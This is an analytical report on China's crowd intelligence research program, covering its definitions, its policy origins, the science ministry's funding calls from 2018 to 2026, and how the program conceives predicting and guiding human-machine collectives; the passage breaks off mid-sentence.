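# How China's crowd intelligence research program conceives control of human-machine collectives

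## What is crowd intelligence, and where did China's program come from?

Crowd intelligence (群体智能, or 群智 for short) is the problem-solving ability that arises when many people, machines or both work together under some form of organization and incentives. In China it is also a field of state-backed research. The State Council, China's cabinet, made it one of five research directions in its July 2017 national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). The resulting program consists of plans, grants and papers, and no single institute runs it. Its contributors disagree on fairly basic points, including what the term covers.

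Open-source software is the most familiar example of crowd intelligence. Programmers who have mostly never met write and repair the Linux operating system, which companies everywhere use. Wu (吴), Zheng (郑) and colleagues (2024) describe such projects as a small core with a large periphery in *群体智能及产业集群发展战略研究*, a strategy study funded by the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Communities like Linux and Apache give each role its own permissions to report defects, submit code, merge other people's code or release a version. Contributors work partly to earn higher roles, which give them more say over the project. The hard part is judging the periphery's contributions and combining the good ones.

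Most of the field's vocabulary applies to this example. An agent (智能体) is any participant that makes its own decisions, and a multi-agent system is a set of agents that affect one another by cooperating or competing. An incentive mechanism is a rule, such as Linux's tiered permissions, that ties payment, reputation or rights to what participants do, so that self-interested behavior serves a goal.

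Emergence (涌现) is the appearance of group-level behavior that no single participant has or plans. *Four development stages of collective intelligence* (Xiao, 2024) recounts the three rules that the computer scientist Craig Reynolds gave his simulated birds in 1987: keep a distance from everything nearby, match the speed of your neighbors, and move toward the center of the neighboring group. The birds form a flock by following these rules, even though none of the rules describes one.

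The meaning of "agent" varies between Chinese documents. In the State Council's "AI Plus" policy, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), agents are products, listed with smart terminals among the applications that should pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In the crowd intelligence literature, an agent can be a person as well as a robot or a program.

### The definition in 2017 and in 2024

*Crowd intelligence in AI 2.0 era* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2017) supplied the definition that later Chinese authors cite. Its lead author, Li Wei, is a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing. The paper defines crowd intelligence as intelligence beyond that of any individual, which emerges from the efforts of "massive numbers of autonomous individuals". These individuals are motivated to carry out challenging computational tasks and belong to an Internet-based organization.

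Li and colleagues made the Internet a condition of their definition because they thought online platforms had changed the scale of what groups could attempt. Older definitions of collective intelligence, such as groups acting in ways that seem intelligent, apply as well to a laboratory team as to Wikipedia.

"Computational" also narrows the field. In much of the work the survey covers, people serve as components that perform a step the machine cannot. reCAPTCHA, for instance, showed website visitors words from old books and newspapers that character-recognition software had failed to read. By typing a word, a visitor both passed a test for being human and helped transcribe the text. The survey also describes image recognition as trivial for people and very hard for algorithms, which was true of some image recognition in 2017 but is no longer a good description.

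In this scheme, machines managed the crowd more than they took part in it. Li and colleagues described machine intelligence as a "crowd organizer and mediator", software that prompts people to take part, assesses their skills, assigns them subtasks and combines their work.

Wu Wenjun, second author of the 2017 survey, led the 2024 study. Wu and colleagues define crowd intelligence there as intelligence beyond the individual's that emerges when large numbers of agents take on challenging tasks together. Both people and intelligent robots count as agents. An organizational structure and an incentive mechanism drive the process by attracting, gathering and managing the agents, which may compete as well as cooperate. Wu and colleagues cite the 2017 survey as if they were only restating its definition, but they changed a good deal.

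The most visible change is the robots. Under the 2017 wording a drone swarm would be at best a borderline case. Under the 2024 wording it is a standard one, even if no person belongs to it. Wu and colleagues accordingly divide the field into four branches:

- multi-agent systems and optimized decision-making, which they treat as the theoretical base
- unmanned swarms, meaning groups of drones, vehicles or vessels
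- crowd-built software, where the participants are mainly people
- federated learning, in which separate parties train a model together by exchanging model parameters and keep their private data to themselves

The 2024 definition also broadens the task. It drops the words "computational" and "Internet-based" and covers challenging tasks in general, above all decisions about complex systems in open environments. That takes the field from labeling images to running cities, financial markets and supply chains. In 2017 the definition described individuals as having motives and a structure to work in, while the 2024 version adds the verb "manage" (管理) without specifying who manages them.

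Using one word for every participant hides differences in how much choice they have. An open-source volunteer can leave. So can a member of a federated learning system, who according to Wu and colleagues weighs costs, security risks and benefits before deciding whether to stay and how much to share. Wu and colleagues describe the members of an unmanned swarm, however, as "controlled agents" (受控智能体) with a certain degree of autonomy. Controlled agents don't need to be persuaded, so "incentive mechanism" has its ordinary meaning for the volunteer and at most a figurative one for the drone. We may therefore learn little about one kind of collective from a result about the other.

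Advances in AI help explain why the definition came to include machines. Wu and colleagues discuss agents built on large language models, and they expect coding assistants to join open-source communities as a population of their own, taking part in everything from requirements analysis to maintenance. They still describe open-source work as centered on human intelligence, with machines assisting. So the 2024 definition does not fix the balance between people and machines, which differs from branch to branch.

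### One Chinese term, several English ones

群体智能 literally means "group intelligence". The character 群 can refer to a flock, a herd or a crowd, so translators have to choose among several English words. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the national plan, by four experienced China specialists, uses "swarm", "mass", "collective", "group" and "crowd" intelligence in different passages. Someone searching the translation for "crowd intelligence" would miss most of what the State Council wrote on the subject.

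Researchers' own translations also vary. Li Wei's team used "crowd intelligence" in 2017. Wu Wenjun's team used "collective intelligence" in the English abstract of its 2024 study and again in its latest overview (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, in *Collective Intelligence*), which covers nearly the same four branches. Xiao also translates 群体智能 as "collective intelligence" in his English title.

Papers that use the same English phrase can be about different subjects. Qi (戚), Liu (刘) and colleagues (2018) also translate 群体智能 as "collective intelligence" in *群智进化理论及其在智能机器人中的应用*, but their leading example is ant colony optimization, a search algorithm modeled on how ants find short paths to food. Psychologists use another term, 众智, roughly "wisdom of the many". In their paper *众智*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a team's general cognitive ability, and they complain that different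 disciplines define it differently.

English-language research adds the condition that individuals must gather information at least partly independently of one another, as the biologist Jens Krause writes in *Collective Intelligence* (2026). The 2017 and 2024 Chinese definitions both require an organizational structure instead.

Xiao, a systems scientist at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, tried to organize the field into stages, abbreviating collective intelligence as "CI".

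| Stage in Xiao's scheme | What it imitates or organizes | Problems it suits | Common English name |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI 1.0 | Mainly the foraging of simple animals such as ants, bees and birds | Finding the best allocation in fairly steady conditions | Swarm intelligence |
| CI 1.5 | Cooperation among animals, such as division of labor or pack hunting | Coordinating an allocation while conditions change | None; Xiao speaks of "swarm intelligence evolution" |
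| CI 2.0 | Cooperation among people over the Internet | General coordination, such as production scheduling | Crowd intelligence |
| CI 3.0 | People and computers reasoning together about hard questions | Coordination across social systems | Meta-synthesis of wisdom |

Xiao argues that swarm and crowd intelligence are incompatible. An ant follows simple rules that a researcher can write down and optimize. People's behavior varies too much for that, so studies of crowds yield results for particular domains and few general rules. He concludes that crowd intelligence came about through a wider change in AI rather than growing out of swarm intelligence. The half-step, CI 1.5, bridges the two because it still imitates animals but looks at how they cooperate.

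The argument shows that the two subjects differ, but "incompatible" is probably too strong. Wu and colleagues put bird-flock models and human software communities under one theory of multi-agent systems. They also criticize the flock models for producing groups without intelligence (群而不智), but they treat this as a limitation to overcome with newer methods. The disagreement matters for control because, if Xiao is right that nobody can reduce human crowds to general rules, techniques that steer a drone swarm will not carry over to a city's drivers.

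Another awkward feature of his comparison is that the stages he most wants to reach are the ones people would find hardest to understand. He rates swarm intelligence low on intelligence but strong on interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why the system does what it does. He rates crowd intelligence high on intelligence but weak on interpretability, and CI 3.0 very high on intelligence but very weak on interpretability.

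Even this paper on terminology once mistakenly uses "swarm intelligence 2.0" to mean crowd intelligence, in a sentence on the path from CI 2.0 to CI 3.0.

### Qian Xuesen and the complex giant system

Xiao's last stage comes from Qian Xuesen, the engineer who led China's early missile program and later turned to systems science. Qian's central concept was the open complex giant system (开放的复杂巨系统). *“开放的复杂巨系统”概念的形成* (2004), a history based on his published speeches, articles and letters, traces the idea from "giant system" to "complex giant system" and then to the full phrase. A giant system has very many parts. It is complex when the parts are of many kinds and interact in many ways, and open when it exchanges things with its surroundings. A physicist can average over the enormous number of molecules in a container of gas because they are so alike, but an average over a city's residents, firms,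 roads and regulations means little.

In *Metasynthetic Computing for Solving Open Complex Problems*, the computer scientist Cao later attributed the difficulty of such systems to their openness, human involvement, societal characteristics and the emergence of intelligence. *Digital City* (2005), from a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, describes the computerized city as such a system and proposes handling it with Qian's method.

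Qian set out the concept in 1990 with Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei. In the abstract of their 1993 English version, which the P2P Foundation's *Methodology for the Study of Open Complex Giant System* reproduces, they claimed that the reductionism of the exact sciences does not suit these systems and that the only feasible alternative is meta-synthesis (综合集成), a procedure that starts from qualitative judgment and works toward quantitative results. In 1992 Qian proposed an organizational form for it, the "seminar hall", in which experts would discuss a problem together with the support of networks, computers and virtual reality. Xiao sees in this tradition a way to combine coordinated control from the top with wisdom that emerges from below.

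The extent of Qian's influence on crowd intelligence is less clear than the Chinese literature tends to suggest. According to Xiao, the team behind the national AI study wrote in 2018 that the crowd intelligence direction was essentially an expansion of the seminar hall for a new era. But the 2017 survey by Li and colleagues lists no paper under Qian's name, and most of its references are to international research on crowdsourcing, auctions and open-source software. Qian's influence is easier to see in the field's ambitions. Wu and colleagues open their 2024 study with the management and "optimized regulation" of complex giant systems in society, the economy, cities and industry. Xiao concedes that writing on Qian's method, the meta-synthesis of wisdom, is mostly interpretation and that the idea remains rather abstract.

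### From "AI 2.0" to the State Council plan

Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, brought crowd intelligence into national policy under the name "AI 2.0". *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) reviews three failures: the collapse of confidence in AI in Britain after a critical report in 1973, Japan's fifth-generation computer project, and Cyc, an American attempt to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. In each case, he argued, AI no longer suited its information environment. The Internet, cheap sensors and big data had changed that environment again, so he concluded that AI needed new goals.

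One of the goals was "crowd intelligence systems organized by machines, humans, and networks". Pan gave the example of EyeWire, an online game from Princeton University in which 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries colored in images of nerve tissue from the retina to help scientists trace its connections. He thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. On that assumption, it made sense to invest in combining the two.

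*交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展*, a set of slides by Wu Fei (吴飞, 2019), another Zhejiang University computer scientist, dates the main steps in the policy, which took about two years from discussion to approval. Pan discussed AI 2.0 with two senior academicians, Xu Kuangdi and Zhou Ji, in July 2015. The Academy approved a major study led by Pan on 21 December and held the opening meeting on 22 March 2016. At that meeting, a leader advised the team to spread applications along the way instead of waiting for the end, and the team then decided to propose a full national science program. The proposal went to the government in mid-May. By July 2017 the plan had passed the State Council's executive meeting and the Standing Committee of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body.

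The study had one group for each of five technical areas, one for applications, and one to combine their work. Li Wei led the crowd intelligence group, with Li Guojie of the Institute of Computing Technology as his deputy. The 2017 definition therefore came from the person preparing the subject for the state. Li Wei's survey appeared about half a year before the plan.

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), in English the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, bears the date 8 July and came out on 20 July. Its five main directions in basic theory match the study's five technical groups closely:

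- big data intelligence
- cross-media sensing and computing, which combines text, images, sound and video
- human-machine hybrid intelligence
- crowd intelligence
- autonomous coordination and decision-making, mainly for unmanned systems

The State Council discussed crowd intelligence only briefly in its plan. In DigiChina's translation, it called for "theories and methods for the organization, emergence and learning of collective intelligence", incentive algorithms and models that researchers can express and compute, and a body of theory based on the Internet. Elsewhere in the plan, it said the technology should support perception, cooperation and evolution nationwide, at a scale of tens of millions.

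The statement on theory does not mention supervision. Pan had included order and safety among the capabilities crowd intelligence platforms should have. The plan lists security separately, among crowd intelligence technologies, and its call to keep AI safe and controllable applies to AI as a whole. Researchers thus had a mandate to organize crowds, motivate them and help them learn, but much less guidance on who should be able to stop them. In November 2017, as Wu Fei records, the Ministry of Science and Technology launched the major project that would award research grants under the plan.

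## What has the Chinese state funded?

The major project of November 2017 is the AI megaproject, whose full name is "Science and Technology Innovation 2030: New Generation Artificial Intelligence". The Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部) distributed the project's money through competitive calls that described the research it wanted. It planned to spend about 2.44 billion yuan of central government money across the calls of 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022.

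Each of these calls included some work on collectives, but the ministry put crowd intelligence in a task's title only in 2018. The first call of 2026 is about AI for scientific research.

The ministry published the first call as *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018). The 2020, 2021 and 2022 calls have the same title apart from the year.

| Call | Planned state budget (million yuan) | Tasks | Tasks closest to collectives |
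|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 | 16 | Games with incomplete information (1.4); emergence of crowd intelligence (1.5); stimulating and pooling group intelligence (2.4) |
| 2020 | 560 | 22 | Unmanned swarms (2.4); risk in social networks (2.6) |
| 2021 | 534 | 21 | Complex dynamic systems (1.3); large-scale multi-agent reinforcement learning (2.5); medical consultation by people and agents (3.4) |
| 2022 | 472 | 16 | Human-machine teamwork (3.1); game intelligence (5.5) |
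| 2026, first batch | Not stated | 6 | Scientific agents (1.1) |

These totals do not show crowd intelligence's share, because the ministry gave a separate figure for only one of the 75 tasks in its four calls, a 2022 task for young scientists on general AI theory and chips (40 million yuan). The 2018 average was about 54 million yuan per task (870 million across 16 tasks), but a chip and a theory of emergence are unlikely to cost the same. Most projects run for three to five years, so the totals are not annual spending.

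### How a call works

A call is a numbered list of tasks. The ministry describes the research content (研究内容) for each task and, since 2020, has usually set assessment targets (考核指标). In 2018 it stated only a general goal and let applicants propose their own targets. A team normally has to apply for a whole task, which favors large consortia. A project can usually include up to five sub-projects and ten institutions.

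科技部 (2021) described a two-step application in its notice for the 2021 call. Teams had at least 50 days to submit a pre-proposal of about 3,000 characters, and then submitted a full proposal.

A draft of the first call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿* (2018), allowed one or two projects for each theory task and gave them three years. The final version allowed up to three projects per task and up to five years.

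From 2020 the standard wording was "1–2 projects", meaning that the ministry would fund a second team only if the two best applications scored about the same and took clearly different technical routes. Both teams would then complete a first stage, and their further support would depend on an evaluation.

Many tasks also require matching funds from companies, local governments or other sources outside the central budget. In 2018 applicants had to bring at least one yuan for every state yuan in the "key common technologies" group, and at least two for every state yuan in chips. By 2020 the ratio for common technologies had also risen to two to one. Theory tasks required no matching funds in any of the four calls.

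In 2018, a university group could take on the crowd intelligence task on emergence (1.5) with state money alone, but a team applying for the task on pooling (2.4) had to find a partner willing to pay half the cost.

### The 2018 tasks

Three of the 16 tasks in 2018 directly concerned collectives. For the most ambitious, on emergence, the ministry wanted a theory of how individual contributions turn into crowd intelligence and ways to guide that process toward a goal. Up to three teams could work on this task.

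The task on games with incomplete information covered situations in which participants do not know everything about one another, such as economic activity or contests between people and machines. The ministry asked for a combination of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), adversarial learning and dynamic game theory that could handle games among several groups.

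The pooling task was the applied counterpart. It covered communication, planning and control in groups, and ways to train group behavior, verify it and make it interpretable. It also covered real-time reasoning and "confrontation" (对抗) in uncertain environments. The ministry wanted a demonstration in large, complex group activities but did not specify which ones.

In 2018 the ministry mentioned systems going out of control (失控) only once, in a different task on hybrid intelligence with a human in the loop (1.6). It asked researchers to couple human judgment tightly with machine intelligence, to avoid bad decisions and loss of control caused by AI's limitations. It gave no comparable instruction for the emergence task, although organizing thousands of participants is arguably harder than organizing one operator and one machine.

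### From emergence to working systems, 2020–2022

In 2020 the ministry shifted from the general question of how crowd intelligence arises to particular systems. It requested a swarm of at least 100 unmanned units for uses such as disaster relief and logistics, and software to detect and analyze risks in social information networks.

Tasks on other subjects also involved collectives. A task on household robots included cooperation among several robots, and one on online education included ways to organize and motivate groups of learners. A task on AI security was mostly about verifying neural networks, but in half a sentence the ministry also asked for at least three automated attack-and-defense techniques involving robust crowd intelligence and recognition of malicious attacks. The ministry was more direct in the swarm task, where it required at least three safety tests of the units' autonomous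 coordination.

The main 2021 task was multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn at once. The ministry set these targets:

- train and run at least 1,000 agents in three or more complex scenarios
- run at least 10% faster than established frameworks such as RLlib and PyMARL, given the same computing power
- support control of different kinds of agents in groups and layers
- apply the technology in fields such as traffic control, power grids and logistics

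The target sets numbers for scale and speed but not for control, so a team could meet it by building a control hierarchy without showing how well the hierarchy works when agents behave unexpectedly.

Another 2021 task, on complex dynamic systems, comes closest to Qian Xuesen's interests. The ministry asked for models of self-organized emergence and for strategies to regulate a system as its behavior evolves. It could fund up to four projects, each with at most two institutions.

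The medical task called for a full human-machine collective, in which doctors, patients and software agents would debate a difficult case over several rounds and agree on a treatment. The platform had to handle at least 20 types of cooperation and conflict and draw on at least 3,000 real medical records. The ministry also required that teams of people and machines score higher on average than teams of doctors alone in a double-blind comparison. Few other targets in the calls test so directly whether adding machines to a group improves its decisions.

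The number of 2021 tasks that count as crowd intelligence depends on the definition. Wu and colleagues treat federated learning and crowd-built software as branches of the field. Under their definition, two more tasks belong at least partly to it: one on privacy-preserving joint learning across a million devices, and one on distributed learning across institutions. A third, on building software through human-machine collaboration, is borderline. The ministry did not describe any of the three as crowd intelligence.

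The megaproject's 2022 call for projects still listed crowd intelligence among the five main directions but included no task named for it. The closest task was game intelligence, which allowed up to five projects. Each team had to build at least three scenarios, including one cooperative and one non-cooperative game, and demonstrate two of them in use.

The human-machine teamwork task of the same year was for settings like automated driving. Its targets included 20% increases in efficiency and in users' trust in the system. Aiming to increase trust without conditions is odd, because more trust helps only if the system is trustworthy.

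The term also remains in a target for a scientific computing platform, which was to build a "crowd intelligence community" (群智社区) of at least 100,000 users. Here the phrase means something close to an online research community.

### Which teams received the money?

University pages and paper acknowledgments identify some recipients, though seldom completely. Luo Jie, an associate professor at Beihang University, lists a megaproject grant on his university page with the same title as the 2018 pooling task. He gives no grant number and does not name the project's leader. Up to ten institutions could share a project, so his entry shows that he took part but not that Beihang led it.

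Beihang is also the university of Li Wei, who led the crowd intelligence group in the study behind the national plan. By 2022 the ministry had a rule that experts who had helped write the megaproject's implementation plan or that year's call could not, in principle, apply. The rule did not cover their universities.

Xiao acknowledges megaproject grant 2018AAA0101200 in his paper on the four stages of collective intelligence. The subject would suit the emergence task, but he does not name the task, and the grant number alone does not identify it. If the grant came from that task, some of the money went into defining the field as well as building systems.

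### The National Natural Science Foundation's forum

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state's main funder of basic research, took up collectives under a different name. At its Shuangqing Forums, scientists discuss what it should fund. Chen (陈), Fan (樊) and colleagues (2021) summarized the 252nd forum in *智能群系统的衍化与协同*. The lead author, Chen Jie, is a control scientist and was then president of Tongji University. Several co-authors worked in the Foundation's information sciences department.

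Chen and colleagues proposed the "intelligent group system" (智能群系统), which they define as a group of different systems, with different kinds of intelligence, that exchange information and have a human in the loop. Physical, information and human spaces affect one another in such a system. Their examples include epidemic control, networks of unmanned vehicles, and traffic systems that link people, vehicles and roads.

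The definition is narrower than Wu and colleagues' in one respect, because it would not obviously cover a drone swarm with no people involved. It is also broader, because Chen and colleagues treat the spread of disease and of online information as ways in which a group system develops, even though a virus is not a participant with goals.

They also discuss failure more openly than the megaproject calls do. Their list of the systems' characteristics includes internal friction (内耗性) and fragility (脆弱性) alongside emergence and openness. They observe that highly intelligent individuals may form a group with stronger or weaker collective intelligence. The open problems they name include the limits of a system's evolution and the minimum communication, computing and control needed for effective coordination.

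For the next five to ten years they recommended funding three scientific questions:

1. Cooperative sensing, or how many sensors and machines can form a shared picture of a large and changing environment.
2. Cooperation and integration, which covers the division of tasks between people and machines, incentives, and the emergence of intelligence from group work.
3. Joint evolution, which covers autonomous learning, explainable group behavior and "information immunity" (信息免疫).

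They divided each question into three research directions. None of the nine concerns how a person would interrupt a system that is going wrong, even though the definition includes a human in the loop. Explainable group behavior comes closest, since a supervisor would need to understand what the group is doing before correcting it.

The forum produced recommendations, not grants, and its effect on later funding is hard to establish. Duan Haibin of Beihang lists a related Foundation grant of 2.87 million yuan, for 2024 to 2026, on stimulating and pooling the intelligence of pigeon flocks. Its title uses the same phrase, 激发汇聚, as the ministry's 2018 pooling task. Duan does not connect the grant to the forum, and research on flocks is older than the forum's concept.

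Collectives are not central to the Foundation's plan for new AI methods either. The three core questions in its guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), are the principles of deep learning, explainable and general methods, and applications in science.

### The 2026 call and the turn to AI agents

By 2026 the megaproject had a new title, National Science and Technology Major Program, and its own program office (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室). The office set out the year's first batch of public projects in *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026). NYU Shanghai (2026) announced the guidelines to its researchers on 17 June in *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"*.

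The call has four directions: a system for scientific discovery across disciplines, a data platform, a computing platform, and a service for safety and reliability. They contain six tasks, each lasting two years. Applicants must contribute at least four yuan for every yuan of state funding, so the central government pays at most a fifth of the total. The office gave no total budget and no longer listed the five directions of the 2017 plan.

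Its largest task funds up to 18 projects on "scientific agents" (科学智能体), which are AI agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyze the results. The projects span nine fields, including new drugs, materials and high-energy physics. Each project's targets include a 95% success rate on the field's main tasks, at least 30,000 users and at least five scientific breakthroughs, all within two years.

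The agents must also connect to a common operating system that can schedule them automatically, coordinate their work and run them safely. Together they amount to a collective of machines. Unlike in an open-source community, the operating system assigns the work, and the researchers appear as users rather than as members whose contributions someone has to attract and combine.

A second task deals with a risk specific to such collectives. The office asked for tools to counter hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, including cases where a chain of cooperating systems amplifies them. It also named poisoned external tools. Three teams are to compete on the problem in what the office calls a horse race (赛马制). The call thus covers work on how errors spread between agents, but in scientific research rather than in cities or markets.

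The turn to agents began before this call. FJSEN reported in *XMU Leads National AI Mega-Project to Build World-Class Embodied Scientific Intelligence Platform* (2026) that Xiamen University held a kickoff meeting on 22 January 2026 for a megaproject grant to build a platform for embodied scientific agents, which can act through physical equipment. The project's partners include Peking University and the robot maker AGIBOT. An award at that date probably came from a call after 2022, so the table probably omits at least one call. The 2026 call also covers only the first batch of public projects.

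Subject to those limits, crowd intelligence no longer looks like a separate line in the national program. Work on AI agents has absorbed only part of it. Research on coordination among machines can be traced clearly from the game and pooling tasks of 2018, through swarms and multi-agent learning, to the scientific agents of 2026. The latest call contains no successor to the other half of the original idea, which was how to organize and motivate very large numbers of people.

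The term is still in use. Wu, Tang and colleagues treated it as a separate field in their 2026 overview, and Jiangsu province lists it next to AI agents among the aims of *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南* (2026). However, the technical areas it names for that year's six AI tasks are specialized large models, AI agents and embodied robots.

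## What does the program mean by controlling a collective?

The program describes control most clearly in one paragraph of the 2018 call, under task 1.5, which covers emergence. The science ministry (科技部) asked for incentive algorithms that people can express (可表达), compute (可计算) and regulate (可调控). It also wanted the theory as a whole to make the group's behavior predictable (行为可预知), its goals guidable (目标可引导) and the process sustainable (过程可持续).

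An incentive can be expressed if it can be written down as an exact rule, and computed if a machine can work out from that rule what each participant gets. An auction rule meets both conditions. Regulating an incentive means adjusting it while the group is working. The ministry wanted "composite" (复合式) algorithms, which presumably combine several kinds of reward, such as money and reputation. It also wanted methods for developing crowd intelligence toward a "global goal" (全局目标).

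For emergence, the ministry chose the words 调控, to regulate or adjust, and 引导, to guide. Both describe steering a collective through incentives, information or rules instead of commanding each member. The choice makes sense for open-source volunteers, because nobody can command them. The ministry did not use 控制, the engineer's word for control, anywhere in this task, though it used that word in the same call for factories and for the group technologies of the pooling task.

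The State Council had asked for less in its 2017 national plan. In DigiChina's translation, the incentive algorithms only had to be "expressible and computable", and nothing in the plan's summary of crowd intelligence theory corresponds to the three aims. The ministry also dropped learning and the requirement to base the theory on the Internet, both of which the plan had included.

Interest in predicting groups was not new, though. In the plan's introduction, the State Council expected AI in general to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help keep society stable. By 2018, prediction and guidance were research aims for crowd intelligence specifically. The funding call added a whole new sentence of aims, which is harder to explain as a drafting choice than one added word would be, and so is better evidence of a change in thinking.

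### What would count as success?

The ministry let applicants set their own targets, but it told those applying for theory tasks to propose a system that others could verify, with test data, a test environment and results.

A small model helps to keep the aims apart. It is an illustration, and nobody in the program proposed it in this form:

x(t+1) = F( x(t), u(t), w(t) )

Here x is the state of the group and t is the time. The levers, u, are things like payments, the information people receive and who is connected to whom. Chance and outside events make up w, and F is the rule by which the group responds to all of this. Suppose x is the number of volunteers who review code for an open-source project. Each month 80% of them stay, and every 1,000 yuan of payments brings in two more. Leaving out chance, and counting u in thousands of yuan:

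x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 2 u(t)

If the project starts with 100 reviewers and pays nothing, it has 80 after one month and 64 after two. Payments of 10,000 yuan a month keep the number at 100.

To show that behavior is predictable, a researcher would have to record a forecast in advance, for a period or group not used to build the model. The forecast should beat a simple guess, such as "the same as last month", but it only has to be right about the group, not each member. In the example, the researcher needs good estimates of both numbers, 0.8 and 2. Years of data from a project that never paid anyone would allow an estimate of the first but not the second, so a model can forecast well until someone intervenes, for instance by introducing payment.

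To test guidance, a researcher changes one condition in a group, for example the payments, leaves a similar group alone, and measures how much closer the first group gets to the target, at what cost and with what side effects. If payments attracted no reviewers, a manager could forecast the decline in their number exactly and still be unable to stop it. But a manager who can predict neither the decline nor the effect of payments can still guide the group by raising payments until 100 reviewers turn up.

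Testing sustainability means following the group for months or years and recording who leaves, whether the work stays good, what the levers cost and how the group recovers from a shock. A project that can afford only 6,000 yuan a month will shrink to 60 reviewers. The rule F may also change, which a short experiment would miss. If payments put off people who used to work for their reputation, and only 70% of reviewers stay each month, 10,000 yuan will support about 67 reviewers instead of 100.

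### Predicting a group from its movements

The megaproject funded an attempt at something close to the first aim. In *Identification method for collective consensus mechanism based on inverse reinforcement learning*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to use records of how a group moves to recover the rules its members follow. The Beihang team includes Li Wei and Wu Wenjun, who wrote the definitions of 2017 and 2024.

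Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. Yu and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other. The first controls simulated agents and is trained to move them like the observed group. The second estimates whether a stretch of movement came from the observed group or from the imitation, and the first network uses this estimate as its reward. After training, the first network approximates the rule that each agent follows, and the second indicates what the agents are aiming for.

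They tested the method on two simulated groups. In one, agents that could see only their neighbors had to gather in one place. In the other, each agent turned toward the average direction of its neighbors, with some random error. The imitations scored close to the originals in both tests, and adding agents made little difference. For a group of ten gathering agents, the recovered reward was higher when an agent turned toward the others, as expected.

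This is a fairly weak kind of prediction. Yu and colleagues generated the data from agents they had built themselves, and they compared overall scores, which is easier than forecasting what a particular group will do next. They also assumed that all agents are identical and share one reward, which may hold for fish or drones but does not hold for people. The paper distinguishes "limited agents" (受限智能体) such as ants and bees, which reach "obedient consensus" (服从性共识), from people, who are "free-will agents" (自由意志智能体) and choose their strategies from inner needs as well as outside incentives. Neither experiment involved free-will agents.

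### Can one number describe a crowd?

Steering also requires a measure of the group's state. Luo Jie, Jiang Xin and colleagues proposed "crowd entropy" (群体熵) as such a measure in 2022, together with a dynamic model of crowd intelligence systems. Wu and colleagues cite that work in their 2024 strategy study when discussing how to coordinate many dissimilar agents so that crowd intelligence keeps emerging.

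Entropy, in the sense used in information theory, measures how evenly something spreads over a set of categories. Li, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligence level analysis for crowd networks based on business entropy*, apply it to the professions in a group. Their "business entropy" is a separate measure from Luo's, but it shows how such a number works. If a group has N members, and M₁ of them belong to the first profession, M₂ to the second and so on, then

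H = − Σ (Mᵢ/N) ln(Mᵢ/N)

Li and colleagues first argue that an even mix of members makes a group more capable. Entropy measures how even the mix is. A group of 15 people in three professions has an entropy of 1.10 if each profession has five members, 0.49 if the split is 13, 1 and 1, and zero if everyone does the same job. Li and colleagues then qualify their claim, since an ant colony needs many more workers than queens. Their full model adds the distance between the actual mix and the best mix for recent tasks, and how actively members interact.

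Entropy therefore measures only how varied a group is, and variety can be good or bad. Li and colleagues judge how well the group is doing by the reward it can expect for its latest tasks. In their model, both the tasks and the reward come from "the environment".

Researchers have not settled on a measure or theory since. In *Behavioral Entropy-Based Measure of Environmental Adaptability of Swarm Intelligence Systems*, Meng, Yan and Gong (2025) propose another entropy measure for drone groups and note that there are still few quantitative ways to assess adaptability. Seven years after the ministry requested a theory of emergence, Jiao (2025), a computer scientist at Peking University, says in *A Contradiction-Centered Model for the Emergence of Swarm Intelligence* that existing theories lack generality and proposes a new one built around contradictions.

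### Who holds the levers?

Wu and colleagues describe steering as a loop of perception, cognition, decision and action (感知, 认知, 决策, 行动). In terms of the illustrative model, perception means estimating the state x, cognition means working out the rule F and forecasting from it, and decision means choosing the levers u. The next round of perception then observes the result of the action.

Their account of open-source software is the most concrete. Tools gather information about developers and projects across many communities, then build a "digital portrait" (数字画像) of each. These portraits help community managers find bottlenecks and judge whether a project will reach its milestones. The system also uses them to adjust incentives as priorities change, recommend reviewers and assign the work of merging code. The developers perform the action themselves. Wu and colleagues list only the first three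 steps for software and all four for unmanned swarms, although they aren't consistent about this elsewhere.

A loop of this kind has an advantage over a one-off forecast because frequent correction makes up for a poor model, but it requires constant observation of the participants. Wu and colleagues report no experiment comparing a group with the loop to one without it, and the loop has no step for reconsidering the target.

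It also leaves open which participant makes the decisions. Pan Yunhe, who brought crowd intelligence into national policy, addresses this question in *Structure Analysis of Crowd Intelligence Systems* (Pan, 2023). Pan starts with ordinary drivers on a two-lane road where a roadblock closes one lane. The number of vehicles that pass per minute equals lanes × vehicles per kilometer × speed. If each lane has 20 vehicles per kilometer traveling at 60 km/h, or one kilometer per minute, the open road carries 40 vehicles a minute. (These figures are illustrative; Pan uses symbols.) At the same density, the single lane can carry that flow only at 120 km/h. Drivers slow down when they merge, so a jam forms.

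A police officer can make the merging orderly but sees only one spot. Pan proposes a second layer, a coordinator that has all the information. In this example, the coordinator is an intelligent road that sends instructions to automated vehicles. The vehicles act autonomously in normal conditions and follow the coordinator in special ones. Pan expects such a system to double the speed past the obstacle.

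The calculation is less favorable than he suggests. By his own definition, the safe density depends on speed. Faster vehicles need longer gaps, so fewer fit on each kilometer, and doubling the speed would not double the flow unless automation also shortened the gaps.

Pan extends the analysis to other kinds of collective:

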